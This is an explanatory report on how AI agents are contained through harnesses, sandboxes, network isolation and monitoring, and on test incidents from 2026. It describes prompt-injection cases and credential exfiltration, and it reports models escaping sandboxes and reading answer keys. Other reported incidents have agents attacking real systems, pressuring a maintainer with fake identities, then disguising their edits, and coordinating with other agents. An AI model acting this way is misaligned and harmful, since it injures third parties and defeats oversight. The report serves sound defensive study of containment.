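# Sandboxing, Internet Isolation and Human Monitoring of AI Agents in Commercial Use

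## What AI agents are and what containing them means

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or a database. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent edits files, sends messages or changes records itself, then uses the results to choose its next step. Companies already sell agents for programming, research and customer service.

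An agent's mistake can take effect before anyone sees it, so the laboratories that build agents and the institutes that test them run them in sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running code with restricted access to everything outside. They also cut or filter the agents' internet connection and have people or other software monitor what the agents do. But paying customers usually want an agent to work with the real files, live accounts and open web that a test environment keeps away from it. How much protection remains in commercial use depends on the measure and on what the agent needs to access to be useful.

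### One bug fix, step by step

An agent's model only produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs the agent's actions, holds its settings and enforces its limits. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes the harness as the layer that provides the tools and manages the text the model sees. A tool call is one action that the model requests and the harness carries out. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool call. A single user instruction can lead to hundreds of calls.

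Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, written for developers who build their own agents, gives a small example of this loop. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model requests the command that runs the project's tests, and the harness returns three failures. The model then requests the contents of the source file and the test file. Next, it requests an edit and a second test run. The tests pass, and the model ends with a one-line message to the user.

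All of those requests go through the harness, which can refuse any of them. A developer can approve some tools in advance, block others and require a person's permission for the rest. A narrower rule can allow only commands that begin with `npm`, the program that runs the tests here. A hook, a piece of the developer's own code, can inspect a call and block or rewrite it before it runs. The developer can also cap the number of rounds or the amount spent, though neither cap is on by default. A cap of two rounds would have stopped this agent after it had read the files and before it changed anything. When the harness refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as the result and the job continues. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

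Rules of this kind check the command but not what it does when it runs. The test command runs whatever code the project contains, including code the agent just wrote. Limiting what that code does requires a sandbox, which works at a lower level and blocks access to files and networks regardless of which command requests it. But the sandbox in Codex applies only to the agent's own shell tool, Bolin writes. Tools that users add through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other services, have to enforce their own limits. If the bug fix required querying a customer database through such a tool, the shell's sandbox would not restrict the query. The remaining place to set a limit is the database itself, which can issue the agent a read-only login.

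*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a research survey by Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), sorts these places into five boundaries: between the user and the agent, the agent and its tools, a decision and its execution, one agent and another, and the whole system and the outside content it takes in. The bug fix crosses all of them except the one between agents. Jing, Hu and colleagues argue that failures which look unrelated often begin with a loss of separation at one boundary and then spread to the others, which is a reason to place limits at more than one.

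### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, sorts the risks by whether they come from the user, the agent itself, or an outsider.

A user can misuse an agent through carelessness as well as malice. Anthropic's examples include a user who tells the agent to bypass an annoying check and one who orders a destructive command without understanding it.

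An agent can also do harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen its own models escape a sandbox to finish a task, search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and work out which benchmark they were running on so they could decrypt its answer key. In each case the model was pursuing its assigned task in a way no one had thought to forbid. Using a more capable model does not straightforwardly solve this problem. Stronger models misread situations and make obvious errors less often than weaker ones, but they also find more ways around restrictions. Although Anthropic is describing its own products, these reports deserve more trust than a vendor's success rates because they go against its commercial interest.

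Outsiders can attack the software around an agent, as they can any software. Agents also face their own kind of attack, prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the agent reads in order to redirect it. For example, someone could hide a comment in `auth.ts` telling the reader to send the project's passwords to a certain address. The harness would add the file to the same running text that carries the user's request. Model interfaces label each item in that text with a role, which indicates how much weight the item should carry, but the model's respect for that ranking is learned behaviour. Nothing in the loop itself prevents a comment in a file from working as a command. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis of research written for governments, describes such attacks as particularly difficult to defend against because the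 text comes from places that neither the user nor the developer controls.

Real cases can mix these sources. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt's routine set-up steps included a request to read the employee's cloud credentials (the keys to the company's rented servers) and post them to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. The exercise combined an outsider's instruction, a legitimate user who delivered it and an agent that carried it out. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic could have stopped this, because the request came from the user and so contained nothing unusual for the model's own defences to detect. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox protects against all three sources, without anyone having to identify which one is responsible.

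### The chance of a failure and its size

Blast radius is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Anthropic treats it as one of two components of risk, along with the likelihood of failure. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each task, and no single failure can cost more than *B*, then the expected loss over *N* tasks is at most *N* × *p* × *B*. Halving *p* halves that limit but does not change the worst single outcome, so a company that could not survive that outcome has to reduce *B*.

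Anthropic says better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood of failure, but the potential damage grows with every increase in capability and access. By May 2026, the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright to do a year earlier.

The size of *B* depends mostly on the setting. Bengio and colleagues, writing about the more extreme danger of systems that escape human control altogether, name three features of a deployment that matter: how critical the connected systems are, what resources and channels the agent can reach, and which actions it has permission to take. The same features apply to the bug fix. An agent working on a copy of the code with no network connection can, at worst, ruin the copy. With a developer's login to a live payment system, the same agent can stop payments, even though the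 model and its error rate have not changed. *B* also depends on the model's capability. Anthropic decided in April 2026 that the blast radius of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too high for release.

Containment limits this second quantity by restricting what an agent can reach or change, whatever it tries to do. Training lowers the first by changing what the model tends to do, and can lower it a great deal, but never to zero. On a prompt injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5 to 6% of cases when they could adapt their attack over 100 attempts. Supervision depends on a person or monitoring program noticing a bad action in time to stop it, and people pay less attention as they receive more approval requests.

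Containment does not prevent an agent from doing harm inside the boundary. An agent permitted to delete files in a folder can delete the wrong ones. Containment also affects how much supervision people think they need. Anthropic offers developers a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended, which is sensible as long as the container holds and nothing valuable is inside it.

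### From the confinement problem to the AI box

The idea of confining an untrusted program is much older than language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to prevent it from passing the data to the program's owner. The program might store the data until its owner next called it, write it to a file or encode it in the bill for its services. It might even signal another program by varying its load on the machine, which Lampson called a covert channel because it was not intended to carry information. Forbidding the program to call any other program would close these leaks, but Lampson judged that rule "quite impractical" because even innocuous requests to the operating system can leak data. Instead, every program it called had to be either trusted or confined too, and the customer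 had to dictate what went out through the remaining channels. Where that was too burdensome, the customer could accept a capped leak, which is similar to limiting a blast radius. Lampson assumed a possibly hostile program with a narrow job, which took an input, returned an output and remembered nothing between calls. The paper dealt only with leaked data and did not consider programs that had to change things in the outside world.

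The later debate about keeping an advanced AI "in a box" started from a very different system. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that a mind both faster and better than a human one could probably take over its human keeper through a text-only terminal, and in 2002 he began testing the idea as a game. One person played the AI and another the gatekeeper, they talked over a private chat channel for at least two hours, and the AI player paid $10 if the gatekeeper refused to let the AI out. Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games and persuaded the gatekeeper both times, which is some evidence about gatekeepers but very little about software. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions, and found that even this would be considerably challenging to control. Both works assumed a system more intelligent than its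 keepers, in a box whose main opening was conversation. A commercial agent already has a shell, a network connection and somebody's login, so it doesn't need to persuade anyone to let it out. But the worry that an AI could persuade its keeper still applies to every agent that asks its user for permission.

### The limits of sandboxes and of human overseers

Bengio and colleagues call sandboxing an effective way to limit the harm an agent can do, for example by restricting its ability to post to the internet or edit a computer's files. But a sandbox also limits the tasks the agent can complete, which matters a great deal for commercial use, and it is not always an option where the agent must act directly in the world. They suggest that deployers (the organisations that put an agent to work) could pilot a system in a sandbox, study how it fails, and only then release it more widely. They do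 not estimate how much harm a sandbox prevents.

Human oversight is only a partial substitute where a sandbox is unsuitable. Bengio and colleagues regard a "human in the loop", a person who can check and override the system's decisions, as essential in some safety-critical applications but often impractical elsewhere. Decisions can be too fast or too numerous for a person to check, as in a chat service with millions of users. People also show automation bias, the tendency to trust a system more than it deserves. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 participants labelled data with AI assistance. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Approving an agent's actions is a similar task, because checking an action carefully takes more effort than clicking to approve it.

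### How a research test differs from commercial use

Most of what is known about containing agents comes from tests, and Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. Models have also become better at telling tests from real use. Five differences between the two matter for containment in particular.

- The data in a test is disposable. Researchers can fill an environment with copies and inventions and delete it afterwards. Some products keep this property: when Claude runs code in Anthropic's web chat service, it does so in a container whose files last only for the session. The company's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, works in a folder of the user's own documents, and damage there is real.
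- Researchers choose the tasks and usually know what a correct result looks like. Customers bring whatever they have. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored much the same on benchmarks as more reliable models.
- The operators of a test are experts. A developer can read a shell command before approving it, and Anthropic does not think an office worker should have to.
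- Tests involve few runs. An attack that works once in a thousand attempts may never appear in a small trial. Over a million attempts at that rate it would succeed about a thousand times.
- A researcher can stop. Halting an experiment costs some computing time and perhaps a deadline, whereas withdrawing an agent that customers rely on interrupts their work. Competition adds to the pressure, because a deployer who restricts an agent's access may lose business to one who does not.

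Test conditions and commercial use differ by degree. A coding agent that works on a copy of a project and submits its changes for review is still close to test conditions, while an agent that issues refunds from a live account is far from them. The tests were not always fully isolated either. In several incidents in 2026, agents under test reached real systems outside the test environment.

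## How research environments contain agents, and where that failed

To find out whether an agent can break into computer networks, a tester has to give it hacking tools and something to attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, regularly runs such tests, and in August 2025 it published the software it uses to contain them. Within a year, agents in tests by AISI and several companies had acted against real people and systems.

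### The layers of a controlled test

UK AISI runs its tests with Inspect, an open-source framework that serves as a harness. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a setup that keeps the model and Inspect outside the sandbox and runs only commands inside it. Nothing starts there unless Inspect sends it in, so an agent that ruins its sandbox still has no control over the software running the test. However, AISI thinks future agents might try to attack Inspect's code from inside the sandbox.

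The toolkit divides isolation into tooling, host and network. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the agent from escaping onto or damaging the machine that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls which outside systems the agent can contact, including the internet. A test can combine strong host isolation with an open network connection, as AISI's did when it went wrong in July 2026.

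The toolkit supplies containers for simpler tests and virtual machines for high-risk ones. A senior person responsible for each test and a technical lead decide how much isolation it needs. AISI has also helped the nonprofit evaluator METR, the testing organisation Apollo Research and its own American counterpart adopt the software, so several of the main testing bodies share this design.

When AISI released its sandboxing toolkit, its main concern was that agents would accidentally damage infrastructure. A sandbox designed for that risk protects the tester first, but most of the victims in 2026 were outsiders. The security company Irregular, whose own tests went wrong that year, says there are limited tools for protecting third parties from a capable automated insider.

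Isolation can also fail to keep information from the agent. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises an experiment from April 2026 in which AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to hide where the agent was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

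Australia's official guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, came out on 12 November 2026, after the incidents, and gives more attention to people and procedures. It is mainly for senior leaders who authorise high-risk tests, such as those in which an agent holds credentials or runs with its safeguards turned down. It advises them to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, to limit its permissions, and to issue short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. It also recommends rehearsing an emergency shutdown, so that operators know they can isolate a system or stop a test. The guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. It covers only testing, not production environments.

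### An open connection at AISI

AISI's July test compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Seven models made 122 runs in total. Each agent worked inside a virtual machine and had to break into the simulated network to retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking in public products. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes both choices as common practice in tests of advanced models.

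In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. They came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who approve changes, into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no harm, but it wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

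The barrier around the host held, and no agent tried to break out of it or attack AISI's systems. But the separation between runs failed, because agents in separate virtual machines could read and write on the same public website. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where developers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the accounts it had left behind and used them. OpenAI (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public view.

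AISI attributes the behaviour partly to the difficulty of the task and to an error in the prompt, which in some runs led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. But some agents acted the same way when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI writes that the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI had not thought that models with alignment training clearly needed such instructions.

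AISI also acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had some warning, having reported on 21 July, four days before the runs began, that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### A wrong setting at Irregular

Irregular tests unreleased models for several leading laboratories. One of its scenarios measured whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's production database. Irregular's engineers invented a company name and checked whether it was in use, but missed a little-known real domain that used it. The prompt gave the model the internal addresses of the simulated target. OpenAI writes that its models were also told they had no internet access, which was false because someone had misconfigured the environment.

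Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs. In a handful, they attacked the real domain, exploiting weaknesses, extracting credentials and reaching a production database. The name clash between the simulated and real domains would have been harmless without the open internet connection.

The same fault affected more than one of Irregular's customers. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company's later review found four cases, all in evaluations that one outside partner had built. In one of them Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was developing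 had broken into a third party's system. Meta also blamed an outside tester's misconfiguration, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

Irregular argues that its incident shows nothing notable about any particular model, since the site lacked common protections and most leading models could easily have exploited it. That is a fair point about capability. The models' behaviour was more excusable than that of the agents at AISI, because these models' operators had told them that everything they could reach was simulated. Even so, a few of them went beyond the addresses the prompt had given for the target.

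Irregular reports failures in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, compared with about 1 in 12 runs at AISI. This gap is little evidence of a difference between the models themselves, because AISI's agents knew they had a connection and faced a task that seemed impossible in some runs, whereas Irregular's agents had a working target inside the simulation.

### Escape at OpenAI and live websites at Anthropic

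Unlike the AISI and Irregular incidents, OpenAI's involved agents escaping an environment meant to contain them. In July, OpenAI said that models under test had escaped their sandbox and compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that the models also stole confidential information. AISI could have prevented its incident by closing a connection, and Irregular by checking one, but OpenAI's incident shows that testers also have to plan for the sandbox itself to fail.

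Anthropic next reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. No outside partner was involved, and in most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

Fortune reported one of these cases in October 2026, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and filling in a web form takes no hacking skill, so live internet access can cause trouble even in tests that don't seem dangerous.

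### How long the failures went unnoticed

| Incident | First known activity | Detection | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber range | 25 July 2026 | 28 July | 4 August |
| Anthropic's models in an outside partner's tests | April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Not given in OpenAI's August posts | Not given in OpenAI's August posts | 21 July |
| False police tip by Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2026 | About two months later | 9 October |

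AISI was the quickest to respond. General security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. But the activity had started three days earlier. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch an evaluation as it ran, and such monitoring could have caught the agents sooner.

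Irregular struggled to tell forbidden attacks from permitted ones. A round of testing involves at least thousands of simulations, usually with 48 to 72 hours to complete them, and the logs are full of permitted hacking, most of which existing monitoring tools flag. The forbidden attacks were rare and usually came hundreds of turns into a run.

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions either, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). When victims don't notice, someone on the testing side has to search old records. AISI had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The known cases are best read as a minimum, because there may be victims nobody knows about, as Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher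 at the security company SentinelOne, told Insurance Journal.

### What better instructions would have changed

AISI had not told its agents what they were forbidden to do online. To test how much telling them would help, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code.

On long tasks, a harness periodically replaces the earlier text with a summary of the work so far. Researchers at AISI edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access supplied the results of its tool calls. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

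After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 edits. After the researchers added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The explicit ban had a much larger effect than the facts about the victim, reducing the attack rate from 100% to 12%. With only 25 samples, the true rate with the ban could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. The researchers point out that a tester would normally put such a ban in the system prompt or the user's request, where a model might give it more weight than in a summary.

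Most of the other models had the same inconsistency, though less severely. Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The researchers suspect this is partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment.

Among the models that attacked, the share of attacking runs containing any explicit reasoning about harm ranged from 11% to 57%. Mythos 5 often argued, on weak grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took an instruction file for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human developer using such a tool would have the same file.

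A tester therefore cannot find out what an agent will do by asking it whether an action would be wrong. Instructions are still worth writing, but they do not limit the damage an agent can do if something goes wrong, and an attack rate of even a few per cent is far too high when the target is a stranger. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) similarly concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

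### The new rules and their cost

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes: controlling internet access more tightly, monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reconsidering how it designed the tests and their environments. Internet access had been the default in its cyber ranges, but staff now have to justify it for a test. AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the controls had been loosest in the tests where agents were trying to hack. The third change includes checking that each task can be solved within the rules. On 1 October, after a pause of about two months, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its evaluation work.

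OpenAI changed its research infrastructure more extensively. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it halted research-cluster work in which advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the new requirements. Any workload that runs model-written code now needs a stronger sandbox, as does software that a model's output could compromise. New network controls separate riskier workloads from the internet. OpenAI designed them so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not be enough for an agent to reach the internet or other internal networks. The company also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges.

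Alongside these changes, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. This was the first time OpenAI had paused part of its development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. It had also found preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

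OpenAI wrote that the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a sum. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused until they met the new standard. Its expanded monitoring adds roughly a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI has since built a central stop system. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That is much faster than AISI's hour, but the delays in the 2026 incidents came mostly before anyone knew they had to decide whether to intervene.

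Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the July disclosures. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it also briefly paused its own cyber evaluations and some training. Anthropic gave METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. In October, when it disclosed the actions taken on government websites, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This rule is stricter than AISI's, which still allows access when someone can justify it.

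Irregular disabled the faulty scenario and is expanding its manual review of what models do during tests. It also plans to recheck invented names before each run, since someone can register a matching domain at any time.

The delays make it less likely that the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products, a possibility some commentators raised, according to the legal news service Out-Law. So does the fact that AISI, which has no model to sell, found one of the most serious cases itself.

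### Whether tests need the real internet

For a generation, technology companies have isolated their sandboxes so that the software inside, such as a sample of malware, cannot damage anything outside. Insurance Journal reported in late August that the summer's incidents had started a debate about whether tests of AI models should deliberately depart from this practice.

Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argues that testers have to get a model as close as possible to the real threat to measure what it can do. Real attackers use the internet, so a sealed test may miss abilities that a model will have after release, and a laboratory might then release it with too few safeguards. Irregular sells such tests and was defending its methods soon after its own failure, but AISI had given much the same reason for its open connection. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber,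 told Insurance Journal that models are already being tested on the internet, intentionally or not. He may be right, but that is a poor reason to test them there deliberately.

The argument for sealed tests is that people an agent could reach outside the test have not agreed to take part. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted was doing ordinary work on an open-source project, and AISI credits human caution with preventing the worst outcomes.

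Much of the disagreement depends on what a test is for. AISI opened its connection partly so that agents could download tools, but a tester can instead supply those in advance or allow access to a few approved sites. This meets one of the main practical needs, though it does not reproduce everything a real attacker could use. It is harder to test safely how an agent treats strangers on a real network, because a direct test puts those strangers at risk.

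Simulations offer a partial solution. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether models given a hacking challenge would attack unrelated parties. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra did this more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. Neither set of tests put real systems at risk, but models can often tell that they are in a simulation. The researchers left Astra out of their replay of the July incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

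But a live connection does not reliably solve this problem. In July, Mythos 5 was on the real internet and still described the real people it targeted as simulated. AISI currently compromises by keeping some access, with network controls fine-grained enough to preserve the realism a test needs. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model says it knows that nothing is real. On this view, testers can learn a good deal about an agent's conduct without connecting it to real people.

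## Sandboxing the agent's code

Every sandbox shares something with its host, the computer it runs on, and a fault in the shared part can let the agent escape. The most important shared part is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and network connections. Programs request these from the kernel through system calls. Stronger sandboxes expose less of the host's kernel to the agent's code, but they generally take longer to start and use more memory.

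### From rules on a process to a separate machine

The lightest sandboxes run a program directly on the host and restrict what it can reach. Seatbelt does this on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The rules might let a command read most of the disk but write to only one folder, and they also apply to any program the command starts. But sandboxed programs still make system calls to the host's kernel. A program that exploits a suitable kernel bug could bypass the rules and reach everything on the machine, which on a developer's laptop includes source code and passwords.

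This protection slows the agent very little. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) found that their own Linux tool of this kind added about 5 milliseconds to a command's start-up and had no measurable effect on a database's throughput. Checking each network message lengthened a round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds, a trivial delay for an agent that waits at least a tenth of a second for each reply from its model.

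A container gives a program its own files, processes and network settings, but it shares a kernel with everything else on the host. *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that a kernel bug therefore affects every container on the host, so a single bug could expose the data of every customer on a shared server. Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, list seven container escapes from 2022 to 2024. One, Dirty Pipe, let an ordinary user write to memory that should have been read-only. Another, Leaky Vessels, was a fault in the program that starts containers and could give a new container a working folder on the host's disk. Researchers now benchmark how well AI models break out of sandboxes, and *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) advises developers to treat plain isolation with Docker, a widely used container system, as insufficient by default.

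Google's gVisor runs a substitute kernel as an ordinary program, which answers most of a container's system calls itself. An agent that breaks this program still has to get past the host's kernel. But gVisor passes some requests on to the host, so *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates its isolation below that of a virtual machine. gVisor also runs fewer programs than Docker because it does not support every system call.

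How much gVisor slows an agent down depends on what the agent is doing. In Moore and Zenla's web server test, gVisor took 220 milliseconds and Docker took 15. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, found that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and 20 to 40% overhead to sequential file reads. It calls this acceptable because the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. That reasoning fits agents that mostly wait for the model, but *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that coding agents spent 55 to 60% of their task time on work outside the model, where a slow sandbox would be much more noticeable.

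A virtual machine has its own kernel, running on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor. An agent that exploits a bug in that kernel gains control of the virtual machine only. To reach the host, it needs a second fault, in the hypervisor or in the parts of the host that support it. A microVM simulates only a few devices, so it starts faster and leaves less for an agent to attack. A full virtual machine simulates a more complete computer and can run a wider range of software, but is not necessarily more secure. Both types still depend partly on the host's kernel. Moore and Zenla point out that Firecracker and Kata Containers, two common microVM systems, rely on a hypervisor built into the Linux kernel, and they cite attacks that exploit this dependence. They sell a competing hypervisor, so they have a commercial reason to stress the weakness.

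The program that enforces the rules also needs protection from the agent. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested four open-source agents and found that all of them controlled file access at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text. An attacker who took over the text processing could therefore get around the file rules. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, instead put the agent and its supervising software in separate virtual machines and used the processor's hardware to isolate them from each other and from the host. This cut network throughput by half or more in their prototype, though they expect little effect on typical agent tasks.

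### Start-up time, memory and upkeep

| Sandbox | Kernel the agent's code uses | Start-up given by Wang and Zheng | Start-up measured by Moore and Zenla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on a process | The host's | About 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) | Not measured |
| Docker container | The host's | About 300 ms | 572 ms |
| gVisor | A substitute, with some requests passed to the host | About 200 ms | 684 ms |
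| Firecracker microVM | Its own | About 100 ms | 2,422 ms |

The two Firecracker figures differ so much because Moore and Zenla timed everything up to a running container, while the lower figures in circulation cover only the virtual machine's boot. Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock themselves but give typical values for the other systems. Moore and Zenla measured all of their systems on one machine, so their column is the better guide to how containers and virtual machines compare. In their tests, a virtual machine takes roughly two seconds longer to start than a container. That delay is significant for a single short command but not for a task that lasts an hour.

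Installing software can take much longer than starting the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared a container with three common Python packages on a machine that had no copy of them. This took 17.4 seconds, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the packages. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a sandbox with a package already loaded, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. But one snapshot per task may not be enough, because in 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions they studied, the agent needed new packages after its first step.

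Memory use is harder to reduce. An agent's computer is nearly idle while the model generates a reply, then suddenly busy when a tool runs. *AgentCgroup* found that peak memory use was 15.4 times the average, so an agent that averages 200 megabytes would briefly need about 3 gigabytes. A virtual machine tends to keep the memory it took at its peak after the tool finishes. In *Tide*, Wu, Liao and Gu (2026) had the harness signal to the host when the harness was waiting and when a tool had exited. This cut memory use by 34 to 45% across three coding agents and made their tasks 1 to 5% slower.

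For developers who run agents on their own computers, the main drawback of sandboxing may be inconvenience. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents, 26 of whom currently ran them in a sandbox. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight had trouble with networking, eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. The survey was informal and its respondents were a technical group, a third of whom worked in security, so sandbox use among developers in general could well be lower.

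Given these drawbacks, a weaker sandbox is sometimes the more sensible choice. Wang and Zheng designed their sandbox for a developer's own machine but recommend a microVM for servers where mutually hostile customers run code side by side. Kingscote (2026), a security engineer, writes in the overview *Sandboxing and AI* that off-the-shelf sandboxes may be enough for local coding agents, but that tests of hacking ability need a whole system of controls.

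### How Anthropic matched the sandbox to the user

Anthropic uses a different kind of sandbox in each of its three main agent products. The choice depended largely on whether the typical user could judge what the agent was about to do.

Users of claude.ai, the web chat service, do not have to judge whether Claude's code is safe to run. The code runs on Anthropic's servers in a temporary gVisor container, which protects Anthropic's systems and keeps customers' data apart, and users' own computers are never at risk. But Claude cannot work directly on files on a user's computer or keep a workspace between sessions. Before launch, Anthropic focused its security review on the software it had written around gVisor, because gVisor itself had already withstood years of attacks. The company reports that the standard components have held up across all three products and that the failures were in software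 it had added itself.

Claude Code has to work on a developer's own machine, with the developer's files and tools. Anthropic assumed that developers could read commands, so the first version let Claude read files freely but made it ask permission to write, run commands or use the network. Within weeks, users were approving requests with little attention. Anthropic then added an optional sandbox that uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. In its automatic mode, commands that stay inside the sandbox run without approval. By default, they can write only inside the project folder, and they need approval to contact a new internet domain.

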